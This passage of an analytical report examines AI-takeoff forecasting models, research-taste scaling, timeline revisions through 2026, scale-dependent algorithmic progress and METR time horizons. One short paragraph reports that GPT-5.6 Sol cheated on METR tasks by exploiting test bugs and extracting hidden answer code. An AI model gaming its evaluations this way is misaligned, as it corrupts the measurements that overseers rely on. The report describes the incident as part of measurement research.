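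Another commenter questioned the use of effective compute as the horizontal axis. Progress in semiconductors followed the calendar slightly more closely than it followed cumulative investment, so a forecaster in 1990 who had adjusted for investment might have done worse than one who extended the trend over time. Someone else cited a comparison of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Inputs usually grow exponentially, so the two rules are hard to tell apart in past data. They give different forecasts if the growth of compute slows, as the project expects.

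### From coding to software progress

Faster coding speeds up research much less than one might expect. Kwa set out the chain of equations in a summary of the model. The first combines human and AI work on all coding tasks:

coding labour = [average over tasks of (labour on the task)^(−2)]^(−1/2)

This is the production function from the earlier models with an elasticity of substitution of one third, so the scarcest tasks limit the total severely. The model then takes the square root of coding labour, because ten programmers working side by side achieve less than one programmer working ten times as fast. Call the result H. Experiments also need chips, and with K for experiment compute, the volume of experiments is

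X = [α × K^(0.65 × ρ) + (1 − α) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ is about −0.155 and α sets the relative importance of compute. Research effort is taste multiplied by the volume of experiments, T × X, and it improves software according to

growth rate of S = T × X × S^(−β)

The last equation is the growth law that Davidson and Epoch AI use, with β measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that AI automates 80% of coding tasks and can do unlimited work on them, while the programmers move to the remaining 20%. The value of α depends on how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research if compute stayed the same. The project's 90% range for this speedup is 2 to 201 times, and a middling value of 20 gives an α of about 0.63. All figures below are relative to starting values of one.

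| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding labour | 5^1.5 | 11.2 |
| After losses from parallel work | √11.2 | 3.3 |
| Experiments, with the same compute | Formula for X | 1.5 |
| Experiments, with ten times the compute | Formula for X | 4.0 |
| Research effort, if taste also doubles | 2 × 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Growth rate of software, once software is 100 times as efficient | 8.0/100^0.315 | 1.9 |

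An elevenfold increase in coding labour raises the volume of experiments by only half, whereas ten times the compute with no extra coding would have raised it about 2.5-fold. Even an eightfold increase in research effort less than doubles the pace of software progress (8^0.315 ≈ 1.9, where 0.315 is the median β with Lifland's inputs), because by then the easy improvements are gone. The project pays so much attention to research taste because it multiplies everything else in the equations and has no bottleneck like the one that limits coding labour.

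### Measuring taste against human researchers

The project measures an AI's taste by its place among human researchers. It gives the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1 and assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI's position, in standard deviations, rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across the AI replacements and the remaining researchers. This average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then faster once AI makes most of the choices.

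Together these assumptions make AI taste proportional to a power of effective compute, E^m. The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of E. Once AI does all the research, and with compute and coding held fixed, only better software can raise E, so

growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β)

If m is larger than β, progress accelerates through better taste alone. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. If β is larger, each doubling of taste takes longer than the one before. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m) to double taste, so the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is

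b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In Lifland's median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, which makes b about 1.2. Each doubling of taste then requires about 16 times as much effective compute and takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, four doublings would take about five and a half years. In the model behind *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7. With the same first doubling and no limit on intelligence, any number of doublings would then fit into three years and four months.

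Results vary widely around the median. With Lifland's inputs, taste alone produces acceleration in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model. Rapid takeoff is possible without this acceleration, since compute keeps growing and further automation of coding helps a little. The simulations reach superintelligence within a year of the automated coder 26% of the time, and within three years 43% of the time. Lifland's own probabilities were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy.

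The value of m is hard to defend with data. The project estimated the rate at which taste improves from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. Those measures differ widely, and taste may not follow their average. Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagree about this rate, or slope, which the AI Futures Project names as the biggest reason for their different views of takeoff. By August 2026 Kokotajlo's slope was 3, compared with the 2.1 that Lifland had been using. Kokotajlo's slope, together with his slightly wider spread of human taste, would raise m to about 0.38. If β stayed at 0.315, each doubling would then take about 10% less time than the last, so the difference between their estimates is enough to turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

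### What moves the dates

The date of the automated coder depends most on the bend in the horizon trend, the current doubling time and the required horizon. The time from there to superintelligence depends most on the slope of research taste. Other inputs can also extend it beyond six and a half years, including the spread of human taste, AI's taste when coding is first automated, the speed of software progress in 2024, and the slowdown from having a tenth of the compute for experiments.

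The horizon inputs also affect takeoff, mostly by changing when it starts. In response to a question, the AI Futures Project ran the model twice with the automated coder delayed to about 2040, once by almost removing the bend and once by lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months. In both runs, superintelligence arrived four years and two months after the automated coder. With a stronger bend, takeoff started earlier and lasted only 2.7 years. The project attributes the difference mainly to compute growing faster in the near future than in the 2040s.

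Early automation therefore tends to go with fast takeoff in this model, the reverse of Davidson's result. The results differ because Davidson fixed the requirement for full automation and varied the requirement for the easy tasks, while the AI Futures Project varies the level at which coding is fully automated. Kokotajlo isn't sure his model's correlation is right. He suggests that if the automated coder comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

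Kwa tested how much of this machinery the forecast needs. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and his alternative has eight, with no time horizon and no research taste. The automated share of AI research is

x = 1/(1 + (E₅₀/E)^v)

where E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks and v sets the steepness of the curve. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa assumed that AI could already automate between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and his median date for 99% automation is 2032. Slower automation and a higher β delay it most.

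Kwa's range for v implies that going from 20% to 99% of research tasks takes between 3.9 and 10.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Most of that range lies above Davidson's best guess for the whole economy. Kwa still gets an early date because he starts so far up the automation curve and assumes software efficiency grows fivefold a year. METR presents these inputs as educated guesses, and the model took about 15 hours to build. The result is good evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on the details of the horizon trend, but not that a single number is enough, because Kwa's model also calculates automation from one number, the product of compute and software efficiency.

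### Forecasts from December 2025 to November 2026

The first large revision came mostly from correcting the old model. With Lifland's median inputs, the *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help research before that milestone. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of improving software, and it had a bug in how it estimated the help from intermediate systems. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute that experiments need. Changes to other inputs added the last year. New data accounted for 0.6 years of that, because horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than Lifland expected.

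Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the arrival of the automated coder. He moved this to mid-2032, chiefly to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data, since the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. He trusted the model over his intuition, which favoured an earlier date, but also wanted to be cautious.

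By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The project now estimated that the horizon doubled every 4 to 4.5 months. In the example with a bend and a required horizon of 125 years, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.25 means the required horizon is reached about 11 months earlier, so new measurements could account for a good part of the change. But the shift is no larger than the adjustment Lifland had made by judgement in December.

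In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, because they had lost confidence in the horizon. They say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

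Better data would make a large difference to the forecast. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 4 in April, while an earlier METR study found figures as low as 1.04. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the model predicts the automated coder in late 2027 if present uplift is 4, and in 2030 if it is 1.04. The surveys also implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to other researchers' impressions, and this delays his date by about half a year.

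The second new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level the authors guess would correspond to an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him almost the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views. All three methods also use the same forecast of effective compute.

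The August model also accounts for the time needed to train a new system before a software improvement can take effect. Earlier versions applied improvements immediately, and adding the delay made takeoff somewhat slower. At the same time, Lifland raised his taste slope to 2.3 and his multiplier for top researchers to 4 after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. If nothing else changed, these changes would lower b from about 1.2 to 1.07, close to the point where taste alone produces acceleration.

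The model then failed an early test. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the authors', had put the chance of a speedup that large by then below 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, whereas Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029.

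This revision came mainly from data, but the data was a single uncertain estimate. With METR's lower figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives a speedup of only about 1.2. The AI Futures Project also kept the old model, discarded the simulations that didn't match the 1.7-fold speedup, and found a median date of February 2027 among the rest. If the model failed because of its equations and not its inputs, the remaining simulations may match the present for the wrong reasons. The project explored both explanations and reached no strong conclusion. Its simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

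### Whether taste follows from effective compute

Several critics doubt that research taste is a general ability that rises with effective compute. One commenter described taste as knowledge of which experiments are worth running, gained by running experiments and studying the results. This knowledge loses value as research moves into unfamiliar territory, so reading every textbook would give an AI a head start but wouldn't keep its taste up to date. On this view, the number of experiments and the ability to learn from few examples should determine taste directly.

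The equations capture part of this, since more experiments improve software, which raises effective compute and therefore taste. A higher β could also represent the loss of old experience. But if a company moved chips from experiments to a larger training run, the equations would imply an immediate improvement in its taste, while on the commenter's view its taste would start to get worse. The model can't show this difference because it gives each use a fixed share of the company's compute.

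Kwa questioned extrapolating taste beyond the human range. If each standard deviation keeps multiplying taste by the same factor, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's, and he had no idea whether that was right. The authors answered that the full model caps taste and that the rule fits reasonably well among people, according to a survey with 12 responses. Kwa also thought that a few top researchers matter more than an average suggests, because they set everyone else's direction. The authors agreed that another way of combining individual taste might be better, but hadn't had time to add one.

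The two curves also determine the order in which AI acquires its abilities. Kwa suspects that coding and taste are two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones, and his own model treats early taste as part of the planning that coding requires. Kokotajlo thought it reasonable to guess that taste would start to improve significantly once AI agents made coding ten or a hundred times as fast. In the project's model with his December inputs, AI reaches the taste of a median researcher in May 2030, when coding is about ten times as fast.

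Early evidence suggests that taste may come sooner. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. At the time, Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift at only 2. These tasks may well be easier than real research decisions, so the comparison is uncertain. Brendan Halstead, the third author, took the result as a sign that human-level coding is also closer than he had thought. That inference assumes that the two abilities rise together. If they can develop separately, the result shows only that taste is ahead.

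In the same update, the AI Futures Project writes that the idea of training compute as one quantity that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, instead of effective compute. In the model, however, this index is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every order of magnitude adds the same number of points. One number therefore still determines both coding ability and research taste.

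## Whether better algorithms act as a multiplier on computing power

The effective-compute models treat algorithm quality as a single multiplier on computing power. Epoch AI concedes in *GATE* that this can't represent compute savings that vary with the size of the training run. Experiments since late 2025 suggest that such savings made up much of the past decade's progress, although those experiments used networks that were tiny by current standards.

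### Fitting a multiplier to past models

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers add parameters and training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a well-known one:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms increase the effective number of parameters and words of text each year, each by its own constant percentage. Physical compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two percentages together give the yearly growth of algorithm quality.

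Fitting the formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 gives an estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed fell almost threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

The result is a constant multiplier partly because the formula can't produce anything else. Ho and colleagues knew this and compared about 90 variants by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. The variants in which the exponents differed or changed over time did almost as well as the one they chose. Newer models also tended to be larger, so it is hard to tell from the historical record whether algorithms improve with time or with scale.

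An earlier method had the same problem. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured rate of progress depends on the performance target. Progress looks slow when the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute, and fast when the target is hard, because they may need an enormous amount.

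### What changed with the Transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, which replace one part of a modern system with an older version. They used a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed after each change to reach a loss of 5.3.

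No single component reduced the compute needed by as much as half. A newer way of normalising signals inside the network reduced it the most, by a factor of 1.87, followed by a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) at 1.67. A newer method of encoding word order gave a factor of 1.44, and a different activation function gave 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

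The savings also did not multiply. Four newer components should together have saved a factor of 3.55, but they saved only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit each other. For the same reason, ablations exaggerate the value of each component.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language-modelling network before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The total saving was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) raises this to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

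The missing factor could come from savings that grow with scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

L − 1.9 = a × Q^(−α)

Here Q is physical compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid.

| Design | a | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
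| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The Transformer's larger exponent means that each extra order of magnitude of compute lowers its loss by a larger proportion. Setting the LSTM and modern Transformer formulas equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer. The ratio of the two amounts is the multiplier:

multiplier ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) × Q^0.39

| Transformer run (FLOP) | Loss above 1.9 | LSTM run with the same loss | Multiplier |
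|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.80 | 10^17.2 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 1.83 | 10^20.0 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 1.19 | 10^22.7 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 0.78 | 10^25.5 | 3,200 |
| 10^24 | 0.51 | 10^28.3 | 19,000 |

The algorithms are the same in every row. A forecaster who measured the multiplier at 10^18 FLOP and applied it at 10^24 would understate the Transformer's advantage by a factor of about 200. If the two exponents were equal, the last column would show the same number in every row, as the models assume.

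A steady rise in compute can therefore look like steady algorithmic progress. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If a laboratory trained the same kind of Transformer every year with that much more compute each time, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

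The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. An influential recipe from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, put most extra compute into larger networks. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10^20 FLOP and 18 for a run of 10^24. They caution that nobody knows how many developers had followed the older recipe.

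For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, the gains combine as follows.

| Change | Factor | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, which doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. That total covers about 3.5 of the 4.3 orders of magnitude that Ho and colleagues found. The remaining factor of 6.5 is left to be explained by data, text splitting, smaller innovations and error. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

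### How much the extrapolation can bear

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the calculation for 2023 has to extrapolate the loss of an LSTM trained with more than 10^25. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives only its author's views, calls the extrapolation heroic. Over that range, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

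The measured exponent may also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and put very little effort into doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs would narrow the gap. Still, the direction of the effect is much better established than its size, because the Transformer's advantage grew within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and an earlier study of speech that they cite found the same pattern.

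*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the multiplicative model as conclusively disproved because progress has strongly favoured large runs. That is fair for a period that includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, but too strong for the refinements since 2017, whose exponents in the same experiments (0.089 and 0.093) are nearly equal.

According to some replies, the study understates scale-dependence. It counts mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold saving, whereas Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites one estimate of sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates differ widely, but in both the saving keeps growing with compute.

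Data is a bigger omission. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and left it out of their total. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared the training recipe of GPT-2, from 2019, with that of the much later OLMo-2. They separately compared a 2019 collection of web text with a larger, more carefully filtered one from 2025. In their small-scale tests, most of the improvement came from the data, though they warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered.

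Better data could act as a multiplier on computing power, or its value could rise or fall with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helps small runs but hurts very large ones, which do best when all the text is kept. If that holds generally, one part of algorithm quality rises with the size of the run while another falls.

### Several rates with one name

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

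Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much of the growth in METR's time horizon comes from software. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same. Ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If that relationship holds, the horizon's doubling every seven months requires effective compute to grow almost 14-fold a year. Physical compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for software, or about half of the growth in orders of magnitude. The 95% range for the software factor is about 2 to 37.

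Estimates based on benchmark scores usually imply faster algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and gives central estimates of 6×, 10× and 20× per year, depending on the method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level with the least training compute, which gives 16× to 60× per year.

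In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of using models, not of training them. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attribute about a threefold drop per year to better algorithms.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Factor per year |
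|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training to a fixed time horizon | about 3.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a fixed score on combined benchmarks | 6, 10 or 20 |
| MIRI | Training to a level that others have already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a fixed score | about 3 |

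The training and inference figures agree on three partly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the two figures have different explanations, and that the fall in inference cost comes mostly from distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and estimates usually leave out that compute.

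Distillation also helps explain why catch-up estimates are so high. A laboratory that imitates a rival can save a great deal of compute without being able to train anything better than the rival's system. The models in this report's earlier sections depend on the rate of decline in the compute needed to train the first system to reach a new level. Catch-up rates overstate this rate to the extent that the followers learned from the leader.

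Other causes are statistical. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 240-million-fold improvement. The benchmark estimates rest on small samples of such comparisons, and developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Companies also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so part of the apparent gain may not carry over to other work.

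The estimate by Ho and colleagues assumes that every laboratory had the same algorithms at any given date, but the laboratories with the best algorithms may also have had the most compute. Epoch AI's newsletter author, who worked on that estimate, says that correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. His own guess, counting all training, is tenfold growth a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that the rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty of his forecast than all the other inputs combined.

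### Reasoning training and longer thinking

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out its reasoning. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. These models also cost much more to run.

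Forethought expects this kind of training to depend strongly on scale. A model must already solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to level off at much lower performance than large ones. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how the saving changes with compute for this kind of training, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining. Forethought concedes that the evidence is only suggestive.

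The recent record also counts against the idea that larger training runs explain nearly all progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. According to its newsletter, capabilities have also improved recently without much growth in training compute. Better data and post-training can explain that improvement, but old inventions that help only in larger runs can't.

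Longer thinking also complicates the multiplier. If a reasoning model matches an older model's score with a tenth of the training compute but uses a hundred times as much inference compute per question, the training multiplier is ten only for a user who will pay for the inference. A comparison that ignores the extra inference compute counts it as better algorithms. This matters in practice because, although the price of any fixed score has fallen, *The Price of Progress* reports that running the leading models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

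### When a local multiplier is good enough

A constant multiplier remains a good approximation for modest changes in scale between similar systems. The fitted exponents imply that each tenfold increase in compute raises the modern Transformer's advantage over the older version by only about 11%, but raises its advantage over the LSTM about 2.4-fold. A forecaster who uses a constant multiplier to compare one year's frontier models with the next year's will make a small error if both are refinements of the same design.

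Whitfill and colleagues offer some direct support. If algorithms act as a multiplier, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give parallel lines for different model families. A common slope explained about 91% of the variation within the Llama and Qwen families, and 95% after adjusting for how the developers had balanced parameters and data. The lines covered about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. But both families are Transformers from 2024, so the test couldn't have detected the effect of a change like the one from LSTMs to Transformers.

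Davidson's choice of 2020 as his reference year also helps, because Transformers were already standard by then, so his unit of effective compute doesn't depend on how an LSTM would perform at 10^36 FLOP. Estimates of the rate of progress are more sensitive to the change in architecture. An estimate for 2012 to 2023 includes both the gain from switching to Transformers and the growth of that gain as training runs got larger, so projecting it forward assumes that both will continue.

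A forecaster who credits algorithms with some progress that came from compute can still get the total right while compute keeps growing at its historical pace. The error appears when compute growth changes. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute with a 155-fold gain for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. These gains correspond to efficiency doubling about every 7 months and about every 13 months, respectively. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

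Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion while still treating better algorithms as a multiplier on compute. In their model, researchers need compute for experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows the discovery of better algorithms. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, or cuts it by about 45% if the number of researchers keeps growing as before. This result depends on their assumption that experiments, not research labour, limit progress. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

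*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case of scale-dependence, in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers could then invent far better algorithms and gain little until they had more chips. Epoch AI's newsletter author now considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but he also thinks software progress has been faster than most earlier analyses assumed, which would make an explosion more likely.

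The evidence also fits cases other than the extreme one. The gain from a scale-dependent algorithm depends on how much compute a developer has, whether or not that amount is growing. By the fitted curves, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would raise efficiency by a factor of 15 for a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP and 19,000 for one limited to 10^24, and either would get the whole gain from its next training run. A developer with a fixed but very large stock of chips could therefore gain a great deal from another change of that kind. Forethought adds that large runs may make possible useful algorithms that nobody could have noticed at smaller scales. We can't tell from the experiments how many such algorithms remain, but the results suggest that past growth in measured efficiency is a poor guide to how often researchers find one, since a single change of architecture produced most of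 that growth.

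## Whether AI systems master tasks in one common order

Even if better algorithms could fully replace extra chips, forecasters could not use effective compute to determine which tasks AI can do unless all systems mastered tasks in the same order and that order stayed fixed over time. To test these two assumptions, researchers need a scale of task difficulty, and the best-known one is how long a task takes a person.

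### Human time as a scale of difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, usually stated at a 50% success rate. The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timing and uses an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

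ln(p/(1−p)) = β × log₂(h/t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. On METR's original tasks β was roughly 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that curve, a system with a horizon of two hours succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

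Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so it is hard to find the point where the strongest systems start to fail. The AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated coder therefore extrapolates far beyond anything METR has measured.

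Cheating is another obstacle. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs in the tests more often than any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts attempts that involve cheating.

The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI systems. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.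 Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

They also found that when a system attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the system's horizon and how long the task takes humans, so something other than length makes particular tasks easy or hard.

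That is a problem for human time as a scale, but AI systems could still share a common order if some tasks are hard for all of them for reasons unrelated to length. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred statistical model works this way, giving each task one difficulty and each system one ability. They assume a single ability is enough and don't test this assumption against a model with several. But they include a term for results these two numbers can't explain, because they recognise that some systems do persistently better or worse on particular tasks than their overall ability would suggest.

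### Levels and growth rates in different domains

If the order of tasks is changing, AI systems should be improving faster at some kinds of work than at others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from the published results of nine benchmarks.

| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
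| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon, because length hardly affects success | None |

Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use. The table below gives the months until each horizon reaches a given length. The last column shows what would happen if computer use improved twice as fast as software.

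| Length of task | Software, doubling every 4 months | Computer use, doubling every 4 months | Computer use, doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 9 | 32 | 16 |
| 40 hours | 18 | 41 | 20 |
| 160 hours | 26 | 49 | 24 |

With equal growth in the two domains, AI systems reach any given task length in computer use about 23 months after they reach it in software. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, each computer-use task has a threshold about 1.9 OOMs above that of a software task of the same length. This gap spreads out the thresholds and lengthens takeoff, but a single-number model can represent it with a wider distribution of thresholds. With unequal growth, the gap varies with task length, and AI systems master 8-hour and 40-hour tasks first in software but 160-hour tasks first in computer use.

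Unequal growth suggests a possible problem with the single-number models, but doesn't refute them by itself. If more effective compute always lengthened computer-use horizons twice as fast as horizons in another domain, a modeller could still give every task, including the 160-hour ones, a correct fixed threshold. But the order of the thresholds changes when progress comes from something that especially helps one domain, such as training on programming exercises.

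For example, suppose that with 2025 algorithms a coding task needs 10^28 FLOP and a driving task needs 10^27. If two years of progress cuts both requirements tenfold, the driving task still needs less compute. If it instead cuts the coding requirement a hundredfold and the driving requirement only threefold, coding needs 10^26 FLOP and driving about 10^26.5. Coding then needs less compute than driving, and no single value of A can describe both reductions.

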